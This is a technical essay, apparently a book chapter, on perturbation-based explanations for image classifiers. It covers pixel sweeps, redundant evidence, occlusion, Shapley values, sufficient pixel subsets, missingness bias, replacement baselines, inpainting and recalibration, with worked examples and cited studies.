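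The class averages are no better a guide. The average image for label 1 blends digits that resemble the hint with digits that resemble its negative, and the average of the bar and the ring looks like neither. Subtracting the average for label 0 doesn't separate the two groups. A linear classifier has the same problem because its map is the same for every image. With a single cut-off at T = −7,762, it would label about 46,000 of the 60,000 images correctly (77%), but its map would show a positive 1, which is the wrong sign for all 14,000 distant images.

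A form of this problem may explain why the solvers' pictures for the logit difference came out unclear. Both groups of detectors raise the logit difference, so a picture made to activate all of them is pulled towards both a 1 and its negative.

### Splitting the images first

Averages can hide opposite effects in many kinds of model, and some recent work tries to detect or avoid this by dividing the input space into regions. *Beyond Global Importance* (Kozlova, Helo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how much the relative importance of a model's inputs changes from region to region. The index runs from 0, when relative importance is the same in every region, to 1. If one input accounts for 80% of the importance in one region and 20% in another, and a second input does the reverse, the index is 0.6.

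This index would probably miss the most important feature of Casper's network. It measures how much of the output's variation an input explains, but not whether the input raises or lowers the output. A pixel that raises the score on one side of the band and lowers it equally on the other would look equally important on both sides. Grouping the images by the model's output, one of the options Kozlova and colleagues offer, would also put near and distant images together, since both have a high logit difference.

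*Regional Explanations* (2026) groups inputs with similar explanations and measures how much the model's error grows in each group when a feature is removed. Grouping is a good idea for this network, but the growth in error again has no direction. A simpler remedy is to keep the signs and group the sweep maps themselves. If each value is an effect per unit of ink, maps from opposite sides of the band should have a correlation close to −1, so even a crude clustering method should separate them. Averaging within each group would reduce the noise without cancelling the 1.

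### Could a sweep have solved the puzzle?

A signed map of one image with label 1 should reveal the hint image, or its negative, to someone who had never seen it, but it would not reveal the rule. Someone who swept only near images would think the network detects 1s, and someone who swept only bold 0s would think it detects the absence of a 1.

We can find the rest without access to the 200 neurons by using the map as a set of weights, computing the weighted sum for every MNIST image, and plotting the logit difference against that sum. If the map is accurate, the points should form a V or a shallow trough, and the edges of the band are where the logit difference crosses zero.

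Casper reports a similar case, in which the hint image allowed one person to find the labelling rule just by playing with the model, without studying its internals. He regretted giving the hint for this reason, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. The person who played with the model found what the network computes, but it took work on the neurons to show that the network uses two separate groups of detectors to compute it. A different network with the same outputs might not have these groups.

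## When does a pixel matter although the map shows nothing?

The miniature version of Casper's network gave a blank map for the image with only its top row filled in, because no single-pixel change was enough to activate either detector. The network's score nevertheless depends on all nine pixels. A map can also be blank for the opposite reason, when an image contains more evidence for a class than the classifier needs.

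### Surplus evidence

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, a and b, and the output

min(a + b, 1)

The output is the sum of inputs a and b, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, erasing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Erasing both drops the output from 1 to 0. A sweep restores each pixel before erasing the next, so it never erases both and reports zero for each. The gradient is also zero for both inputs.

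A larger step helps when a score flattens with the brightness of a single pixel, but it doesn't help here because the other pixel keeps the score on the flat part.

Redundancy of this kind is one type of interaction, in which changing several pixels together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The table adds two other types, AND, computed here as min(a, b), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Positive values in the table mean that erasing lowers the score.

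| Score | a, b | Score before | Erase a | Erase b | Erase both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, (a + b) / 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| min(a + b, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| AND | 1, 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1, 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

With AND, each input gets credit for the whole score, as with the earlier product of two pixels. With exclusive-or, erasing pixel a raises the score if pixel b has ink and lowers it if b is blank, so the maps of two images can have opposite signs at the same pixel.

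Lighting pixels one at a time on a blank image reveals some of the pixels that an erasing sweep misses. For min(a + b, 1), lighting either input raises the output by 1, so both appear in the map. The inputs of AND don't appear, because lighting one does nothing while the other is dark. Running both sweeps on an MNIST classifier takes only 1,568 runs on altered images, and a pixel that is blank in one map may stand out in the other.

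Erasing pixels two at a time would also reveal the redundancy in min(a + b, 1), but an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. If three pixels each carry enough evidence alone, the search has to cover about 80 million triples.

### Why real images have so much surplus

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, both in photographs and in MNIST's pen strokes. Erasing one pixel leaves a stroke recognisable and affects a patch of fur or sky even less.

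Similar neighbours produce a blank map only if the network also flattens its response somewhere, because in a weighted sum, erasing a pixel has the same effect whatever its neighbours contain. Convolutional networks flatten the response in several places. The first-layer filters in Zeiler and Fergus's network cover 7 by 7 pixels, so one pixel is a small part of each filter's sum. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any sum below zero, so a change that leaves the sum below zero has no effect. Max pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small block of positions. If the two largest responses in a block are 0.90 and 0.88, erasing the larger one lowers the result by only 0.02.

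Max pooling dampens decreases in a response much more than increases. If the largest response in a block is 0.90 and a stray pixel produces a response of 2 there, the full 2 passes to the next layer instead. This may partly explain why erasing pixels one at a time can produce a nearly blank map for an image that a single bright yellow pixel can still push into another class.

It isn't clear how common surplus evidence is on MNIST. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing up to 157 pixels chosen by several methods. Integrated Gradients, which passes through the range where the output still responds, did about as well as gradient times input. They infer that saturation is not common on MNIST. The result is reasonable support for that inference where it concerns the evidence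 for one digit over another in one network. But Ancona and colleagues' handwritten 0, whose empty centre mattered only when many pixels changed together, shows that MNIST has joint effects that a sweep misses.

### Covering a patch

The oldest remedy is to change a whole neighbourhood at once, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. For every position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and which class had the highest probability. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top class changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most, although the lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer. They concluded that the network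 finds the object and doesn't just rely on its surroundings. They published three such examples, enough to show that this happens but too few to show how often.

The size of the square matters a lot. Suppose a stroke is two pixels wide and five pixels tall, each of its ten pixels adds 0.2 to a total, and the score is that total capped at 1. The total is 2, so a square lowers the score only if it removes more than five of the stroke's pixels.

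| Size of square | Most stroke pixels it can cover | Largest drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 by 3 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 4 by 4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 5 by 5 | 10 | 1 |

Someone who tried only the two smallest squares would conclude that the classifier ignores the stroke. The 5 by 5 square reveals it, but in a map that plots one value at each square's centre, the two-pixel-wide stroke appears four pixels wide.

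The squares can be large in practice. MathWorks' tutorial *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity* uses a 71 by 71 pixel square, about a tenth of the picture, on a photograph of a man playing a French horn. Centring the square on every pixel in turn takes more than 50,000 runs, as many as a single-pixel sweep. The score for "French horn" was lowest when the square covered the valves and their slides rather than the bell. With the square at one position on the horn, the network classified the picture as "notebook", which suggests that it sometimes responds to the grey square as an object and not only to the loss of what is underneath.

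Covering a square of any reasonable size doesn't help if the redundant evidence is in two distant places. In a photograph of two similar dogs, covering one leaves the other visible, so the map may be faint over both.

### Changing many scattered pixels at once

Random masks can hide both dogs at once. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) describes RISE as using random occlusions to work out what each pixel contributes. RISE makes many copies of the image, hides random parts of each one, records the classifier's score for each, and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it was visible.

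In the example min(a + b, 1), suppose each input is hidden half the time. When a is visible, the output is always 1. When a is hidden, the output is 1 only if b is visible, so it averages 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is the effect of a that the sweep did not detect. The same calculation gives 0.1 for each pixel in the ten-pixel stroke.

A pixel's average is noisy because it also depends on which other pixels happened to be hidden. Halving the random error takes four times as many copies. Hiding blocks instead of single pixels reduces the number of copies needed but blurs the map.

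LIME starts in a similar way, by dividing the picture into regions and hiding random sets of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores and reports the weights. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) points out that a poor division into regions makes the ranking worse. Redundancy causes another problem. If all four combinations of a and b count equally in the fit, the weighted sum gives each input 0.5, which seems right, though it predicts 1.25 for the intact image instead of 1. But LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If each additional hidden region cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, the two values fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. As LIME concentrates more closely on the original image, its values get closer to the sweep's zeros.

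A mask can be learned by search instead of chosen at random. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) describes joint work with Andrea Vedaldi on methods that learn which regions most affect the prediction when they are edited out. An optimiser adjusts the mask in small steps, balancing its effect on the score against its size or smoothness.

The result depends on the optimiser's objective. The smallest mask that destroys the score of min(a + b, 1) must hide both inputs. If the objective is instead to preserve the score while showing as little as possible, the optimiser keeps an arbitrary one of the two inputs and hides the other. A reader of this second mask could easily think that the hidden input doesn't matter.

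These searches also take a lot of computation, because each image needs its own. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) avoid this by training a mask-making network together with the classifier. The network replaces unneeded areas with random noise with the same mean and spread as the image. It could satisfy a simple penalty on the mask's total size by dimming the whole picture, so they push the mask's values towards 0 or 1. Once trained, the network produces a mask in a single pass. However, the method explains a classifier that learned to work with masks, not one that already exists, and its masks show which regions suffice, not everything that contributes.

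### Shapley values

The Shapley value accounts for interactions more systematically. To compute it, we start with a blank image, add the real pixels one at a time in some order, and record how much each one changes the score. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

The inputs of min(a + b, 1) can be added in two orders. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half, and the two values sum to the output's total change of 1.

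Sharing the credit this way loses information, though. For AND, adding the first input does nothing and adding the second raises the score by 1, so the values are again one half each. The Shapley map is therefore the same whether two pixels can replace each other or are both indispensable. For exclusive-or with both inputs at 1, adding the first input raises the score by 1 and adding the second lowers it by 1. Both averages are zero, so the Shapley map is blank, while the sweep shows −1 for each input.

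| | min(a + b, 1) | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep (a, b) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Shapley value (a, b) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Smallest set that gives the same output alone | a or b | a and b | none needed |
| Smallest set whose removal changes the output | a and b | a or b | a or b |

All the columns are for an image with a = b = 1. For exclusive-or, a blank image gives the same output as this one. Unlike the Shapley value, the sweep gives a different result in each case. However, only the Shapley value gives any credit to the inputs of min(a + b, 1).

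Computing exact Shapley values for 784 pixels takes too much computation, so programs estimate them by sampling random orders of the pixels. On an MNIST image, one order takes 784 runs of the network, and a thousand orders take 784,000. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, is a fast approximation of Shapley values. It compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, such as a blank one, and passes the differences back through the network in a single pass. For min(a + b, 1), it gives each input one half. DeepLIFT needs access to the network's internals, and its result depends on the rule chosen. One rule assigns all of min(a, b) to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does, while a more elaborate rule splits it equally.

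### Sweeping again after each removal

Sweeping alone can reveal redundancy if we don't restore every pixel. After each sweep, we erase the pixel that matters least and sweep the remaining ones. Take min(a + b, 1) with both inputs equal to 1. The first sweep gives both inputs a score of zero, because erasing either one leaves the output at 1. Once one input is gone, the next sweep gives the other a score of 1.

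Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) use this procedure in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* to find sufficient input subsets, which are minimal groups of pixels that keep the classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold when all other pixels are set to the average pixel value. A tie like the one in the first round can affect the result. In one of their networks, the retained pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the picture, which they traced to how the program broke ties.

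Repeating the sweep takes 524,800 classifier runs for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1.3 billion for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore ranked the pixels by gradient and removed many at a time. The resulting subsets are still sufficient, as can be checked from the classifier's output, but they may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset of pixels that was enough for 99% confidence made up less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of the subsets missed the object. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Four people shown CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels left classified 19.2% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Three kinds of network, none of them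 trained on such images, classified between 92% and 95% correctly, almost exactly the same as on full images.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier treats pixels that mean nothing to a person as strong evidence for a class. They also found it in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. Averaging several networks, or randomly dropping pixels during training and testing, made the pixel subsets larger.

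### Do sparse subsets explain the original decision?

A network that classifies an image confidently from only 50 pixels doesn't necessarily rely on those pixels when it is given all 1,024. If a few pixels of a dog photograph could also produce a confident "teapot", then finding a few that produce a confident "dog" would do little to explain why the network recognised the dog in the full photograph.

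Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, ran a similar test on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, adding scattered pixels to a blank canvas to raise the score of a chosen class. The network's confidence rose steadily as they filled in up to 2% of the canvas. This shows that an almost empty picture can get a confident answer without containing anything recognisable. It is less direct evidence about Carter and colleagues' subsets, because the added pixels didn't come from a photograph of the class.

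Pixels outside the object can also decide how a model classifies a complete photograph. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes vision transformers that mistook a lemon for a golf ball because of the grass in the background, and a tank for a tram because of the cables above it. Further training that shifted the models' heat maps from the background towards the object corrected these mistakes. However, these cases involve whole backgrounds rather than 50 scattered pixels.

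Carter and colleagues' best reply to the objection is a retraining experiment. They kept 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image and trained new networks on these alone. On test images reduced in the same way, the new networks were about as accurate as ordinary networks are on full images (92.5% for one design). With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, accuracy was only about 50%. On ImageNet, new networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, against about 77% for the original network on full images. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns in the data and are not just a quirk of overconfident networks.

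In this experiment, the positions of the remaining pixels could reveal the class even if their colours did not, because the original network's prediction from the whole image guided the choice of pixels. As an extreme case, a procedure that kept the top left corner of every cat image and the bottom right corner of every dog image would make the two classes easy to tell apart. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid revealing the right answer for misclassified images, but these networks' predictions are correct more than nine times out of ten.

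The same paper's transfer test also supports caution. One network selected a set of subsets, each containing 5% of an image's pixels, and classified 94.8% of them correctly. Another network of the same design, trained on the same full images, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. If the subsets contained the evidence that good classifiers generally use, the second network should have done much better.

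The study is therefore strong evidence that these networks need very little of an image to reach a confident answer, but weaker evidence about which pixels decide the answer when the whole image is present. The first finding matters more for reading a sensitivity map, because if 5% of the pixels can be enough, the other 95% may contain a lot of information the network doesn't need.

### Newer work on minimal pixel sets

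Several studies from 2025 and 2026 search for the smallest set of pixels from which the classifier still predicts the original class when all other pixels are masked. Finding the true minimum would require testing every subset (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023, *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*), so all practical tools approximate it. The tool ReX divides the image into four parts, masks every combination of them, and subdivides the combinations that keep the class. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions, ranks the pixels by how much they contributed, and adds them to a blank image in that order until the classifier predicts the original class again.

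Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 15 ImageNet models and 1,000 images. The average pixel set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to 25% for an Inception network. A vision transformer with a billion parameters needed 5.4%. Different models also used different pixels. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlaps between the best models of the five types ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

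Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images have larger sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6% of the image. Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The two studies define "sufficient" differently. Carter and colleagues require a fixed level of confidence, whereas ReX requires only that the class ranks first, however low its probability. The studies also used different images and networks, so the size of a set is not yet a reliable sign of an error.

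A "sufficient" set of pixels can explain a decision poorly if it yields low confidence. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a washbasin image that a network classified with 60% confidence. With only the minimal sufficient set, "washbasin" was still the top class, but at 4% confidence, and restoring the original confidence took 82% of the image. Across three models and three datasets, ReX needed about 4% of the image to recover the class but about 53% to recover the confidence as well.

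Kelly and Chockler also distinguish sufficient pixels from necessary ones, whose removal changes the answer. A set that is both is called "complete". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adopts this definition for medical images. In one photograph, removing the complete set for a colobus monkey changed the network's answer to guenon, another kind of monkey, so the removed pixels had affected only which kind of monkey the network identified.

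*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) notes that one image often has several minimal sets. When two of them share no pixels, the classifier behaves much like min(a + b, 1) on that image, because erasing any one pixel leaves at least one set intact. No single erasure could then change the answer if adding pixels to an intact set never changed it, but in real networks it can. Kelly and Chockler found a minimal set that was classified as a ladybird, but the answer changed to newt when they restored 10 or 20 more of the photograph's pixels (their paper gives both numbers).

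### Reading a blank area

A zero in a sweep shows only that setting this pixel to v, with every other pixel unchanged, doesn't change this output. It doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the pixel. The table lists the other common explanations for a zero, with a test for each.

| Why the value may be zero | Test |
|---|---|
| The pixel already equals v | Repeat the sweep with another replacement value |
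| Rounding hides a small change in probability | Read the logits |
| Nearby pixels supply the same evidence | Cover patches of increasing size |
| Distant pixels supply the same evidence | Hide random sets of pixels across the whole image |
| The pixel works only with another that is absent | Sweep other images, or fill in pixels together |

A natural first test is to cover the whole area that is blank on the map at once. If the score drops, the area matters. If it doesn't, the classifier doesn't need the area in this image, but the area may still contain evidence that duplicates evidence elsewhere in the image. Masking everything except the area can reveal this. In the photograph of two dogs, covering the left one may change nothing, even though the left one alone is enough for a confident "dog".

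If none of the tests shows an effect, it is reasonable to treat the area as unimportant for images like this one, though an untested combination could still have an effect. The sweep alone supports a firmer conclusion only if the classifier is known to be a weighted sum. In that case, a zero at a pixel whose value differs from v means that the pixel's weight is zero, so the pixel has no effect whatever the rest of the image contains.

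## Can the model's answers on altered images be trusted?

Masking everything except one area produces an off-distribution image, one unlike the images in the training set. The classifier still returns scores for it, as it does for any grid of numbers of the right size. If the score for a class drops, the alteration may have removed evidence for that class, added something else the classifier responds to, such as a hard edge or a dark square, or both. A sensitivity map shows only the total effect and can't separate the two.

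In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of a flatworm photograph and ran ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, on the result. The scattered black squares made the photograph look a little like a crossword, and the network gave wrong answers such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". It did so whether the squares covered the most relevant parts of the photograph, the least relevant parts or random ones.

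### How strange is one altered pixel?

Changing a single pixel is a much smaller disturbance, since it alters only one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph. But the changed pixel may be very unusual compared with its neighbours. In a clear sky, a pixel's value might be predictable from the surrounding pixels to within 2 steps on the 255-step scale. Setting that pixel to black could move it by 200 steps, a hundred times the usual error. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) make the same point in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, using the example of a red pixel in a clear-blue sky.

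Implausible colours are probably not the only reason that changing a single pixel affects a classifier's output. In their 2017 paper, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced one pixel at a time with values chosen to fit its surroundings. They expected no effect on the classifier, AlexNet, but found a measurable one. They show this on an example image and don't say how large the effect was.

Erasing one pixel of a handwritten digit leaves a small gap in a stroke. Adding a dot to the background is a stranger change, and it sometimes caused errors in Kügler and colleagues' line classifiers. However, *AESOP* tested single-pixel changes exhaustively and found very few MNIST digits that any such change could cause to be misclassified.

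The model's answers are harder to trust when the sweep uses a blank canvas, because the dot is the only thing on it. An average MNIST digit has about as much ink as a hundred full pixels, so the blank canvas and the canvas with one dot are both unlike the digits the model was trained on, and the sweep subtracts the model's output for one from its output for the other. In a network of ReLU units, a real digit may activate units that a dot leaves inactive, so a pixel's effect on the canvas can differ from its effect in a digit, even in sign.

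### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues measured how the problem grows as more of the image disappears. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the squares at random, most salient first or least salient first. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed squares black. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters to ResNet-50's 26 million). A vision transformer turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position, and it can process any number of tokens. For ViT-S, they therefore left out the tokens of the removed squares.

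With half of the squares blacked out at random, many of ResNet-50's answers fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's answers stayed spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused the changes, rather than the loss of what they covered. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers were largely unrelated to the original ones. When the transformer changed its answer, the new class was usually related to the old one.

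Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They got similar results when they filled the squares with the average colour of the data set, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but also removed less information, and a person could still roughly identify many fully blurred photographs. The bias appeared at every square size from 14 by 14 to 56 by 56 pixels and was weaker for very large squares. Even the smallest square contained 196 pixels, so these experiments did not measure how strong the bias is for a single pixel.

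The main comparison changes both the network and the way squares are removed. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for the transformer too. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the tokens. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs with half their squares blacked out was much less prone to the bias, so familiarity with such images matters too.

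The bias can make an explanation depend on an arbitrary choice of fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours for the hidden regions. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under two colours agreed only slightly better than random selections would. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified but transformers with dropped tokens classified correctly.

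Dropping tokens can't fix a single-pixel sweep, because each token covers a whole square of pixels. When the region to be removed covered only part of a square, Jain and colleagues dropped the entire token.

### Is there a neutral replacement value?

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) looked for an alternative to black for Integrated Gradients, which needs a baseline image to represent missing content. With a black baseline, the method gives black pixels a value of zero, as an erasing sweep does, even when they are part of a killer whale. In their medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so a program that uses zero to mean "unknown" is entering an alarming measurement.

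They compared several alternatives to a constant colour, each with its own weakness:

| Replacement | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The value furthest from each pixel's own | The result still contains a lot of information about the original image |
| A blurred copy of the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they get little credit |
| Random noise | Some values match the original by chance, unless one averages over many draws |
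| Other images from the training set | The averages take more samples to settle |

Sturmfels and colleagues don't choose a best baseline. They ranked pixels with each baseline and then replaced the top-ranked ones. The blurred baseline did especially well when the replacement was also a blur. Part of a map's score on this kind of test comes from using the same definition of "missing" as the test.

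Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, suggest two requirements for a good fill. It should remove information, which they measure by how far the logits fall, and it should keep the altered image close to the training data, which they measure by comparing the network's internal response with its responses to training images. None of the existing fills they tested met both requirements, and those that removed the most information also moved the images furthest from the training data. When they gave the network images made entirely of fill, it still predicted a class confidently for most of the fills, so a plain grey picture that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the network.

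Picard and colleagues construct a separate fill for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations feeding the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of real photographs. This gave a better compromise between the two requirements. The resulting images looked very different from one network to another, so what counts as "empty" depends on the model. The method requires access to the network's internals, and they acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image.

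### Averaging over plausible values

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, prediction difference analysis, avoids choosing a single replacement value. It works as follows:

1. Choose a window, usually 10 by 10 pixels, inside a larger square of 14 by 14.
2. Draw ten sets of values for the window from a Gaussian model of how nearby pixels vary together, given the pixels in the surrounding frame.
3. Run the classifier on the ten resulting pictures and average the probabilities for the class of interest.
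4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds for the original picture.
5. Repeat for every window position, then give each pixel the average result of all the windows that contain it.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 window positions, so the method takes about 460,000 runs. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues needed an average of 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

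Filling the window with pixels that fit the surroundings gave maps more concentrated around the object than filling it with pixels from the same place in other photographs. The second method, though simpler, gave high map values to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance in a picture of a saxophone.

Replacing a pixel with plausible values instead of erasing it changes what the map measures. Suppose the score is a weighted sum in which one pixel has a weight of 2. If the pixel's value is 0.9 and its surroundings also suggest 0.9, replacing it with plausible values doesn't change the score on average, while setting it to 0 lowers the score by 1.8. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel stands out only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

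The quality of the fill is another limit. The frame around the window is only two pixels wide, and a Gaussian model can't produce a convincing ear or wheel. Zintgraf and colleagues expected more sophisticated generative models to give better results but require much more computation.

### Filling the gap with realistic content

Inpainting models fill a hole in a picture with content that fits the rest of the scene. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used one to study a program that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the detected seals with a segmentation model, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water, and ran the detector again.

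In 36 of 44 photographs (82%), the detector no longer found any seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the seals and replacing the background. Across 660 combinations of photographs and new backgrounds, detection failed in only 42 (6.4%). Together, the experiments are good evidence that the detector responds mainly to the seals rather than their surroundings. The second also helps rule out the possibility that any large edit would have stopped the detections.

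Replacing seals with boats worked less well. The generator produced a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 attempts, and the detector labelled half of these as seals. In one case, two replacements looked similar, but the detector found nothing in one and reported a detection at 45% confidence in the other. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in both the generator and the detector. They also warn about the computing time, citing five days on one high-end graphics processor for 50,000 generated images. At that rate, generating a separate fill for every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph would also take about five days.

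*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) added a faster inpainting model, LaMa, to LIME. In one photograph, the mask hid three rose hips but left small traces of them at its edge, and LaMa used those traces to paint the rose hips back in. A realistic fill can therefore restore the object it was meant to remove. Extending the mask by a few pixels hid the traces, and LaMa then filled the region with background.

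The table compares their version with ordinary LIME and with an earlier version that used the inpainting model DeepFill. The first column of figures measures how much the altered pictures differ from real photographs in a classification network's internal features. The second measures how well the rankings of the top ten regions agree over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Fill used in LIME | Difference from real photographs | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
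|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the region | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.723 | about 9 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 | about 12 |

Images filled in by DeepFill differed more from real photographs than images with plain patches of colour did, so using a generator doesn't guarantee realism. LaMa's images were much closer to real photographs, but the explanations made with them were slightly less stable than ordinary LIME's. Lindl and colleagues think this is partly because LaMa's fill for one region depends on which other regions are hidden, while an average colour is always the same.

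Each explanation was scored by cropping the picture to the highlighted area and testing how well the classifier recognised the crop. Lower scores are better. LaMa's best average over 100 images was −1.82, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME. This improvement is small compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of the scores spanned more than 1.

### Correcting the model's confidence

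*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) introduces ReCalX, which leaves the altered image as it is and adjusts the classifier's output to improve calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Many networks are badly calibrated on masked images, so a drop in confidence from 90% to 60% may not reflect a real drop in the chance of being right.

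The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, T, before softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX uses a different T for each amount of masking. An earlier paper, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, sets out the steps:

1. Divide the possible amounts of masking into ten levels, from 0–10% of the image to 90–100%.
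2. For each level, take 200 labelled images and mask each one in ten random ways.
3. Find the T that makes the probabilities for these 2,000 altered images fit the true labels best.
4. When explaining a prediction, apply the T for the share of the image that is hidden.

The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of masking on ImageNet, with masked pixels set to zero. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. SigLIP is trained on images and text together.

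| Model | No correction | One T for all images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

For most of these models, the error without correction tended to grow with the amount of masking. ResNet50 did worse at low levels of masking, so a smaller mask isn't always safer.

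Recalibration also made explanations more stable under tiny changes to the image. For the vision transformer, the average sensitivity of LIME's explanations to such changes fell from 1.50 to 1.16. It mainly requires labelled images and some computation beforehand. Decker and colleagues put the extra time during explanation at a few milliseconds.

They also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort an individual explanation, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. At 95% confidence, it allows an average squared error of at least 4.9, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them can't exceed 4.

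A more serious limit is that dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order. If black squares make a network classify an image as "crossword puzzle", recalibration changes only its confidence. ReCalX also does almost nothing for a single-pixel sweep. The original image and every altered copy fall into the lowest level of masking and share the same T, so a logit map keeps the same pattern. The method is more useful for LIME and Shapley values, which combine results from lightly and heavily masked images.

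### Switching off parts of the model

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a method that leaves the image unaltered and supplies a separate mask of the pixels to ignore, so it needs no replacement pixels. After each convolutional layer, the program calculates what share of each unit's input comes from unmasked positions. It sets the unit's activation to zero if that share is at or below a chosen threshold, then passes an updated mask to the next layer. Chanchal and colleagues prove that the modified network gives the same output as the original when nothing is masked.

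One study used deactivation to find small sets of pixels that are enough to keep the original class, and compared them with the sets found by ordinary masking. It tested three convolutional networks on 150 images from each of three data sets. For a photograph of an ibex, masking with four different fill values produced four sets of pixels that the network classified as "ibex" although none of them overlapped the animal, whereas the set found by deactivation did overlap it.

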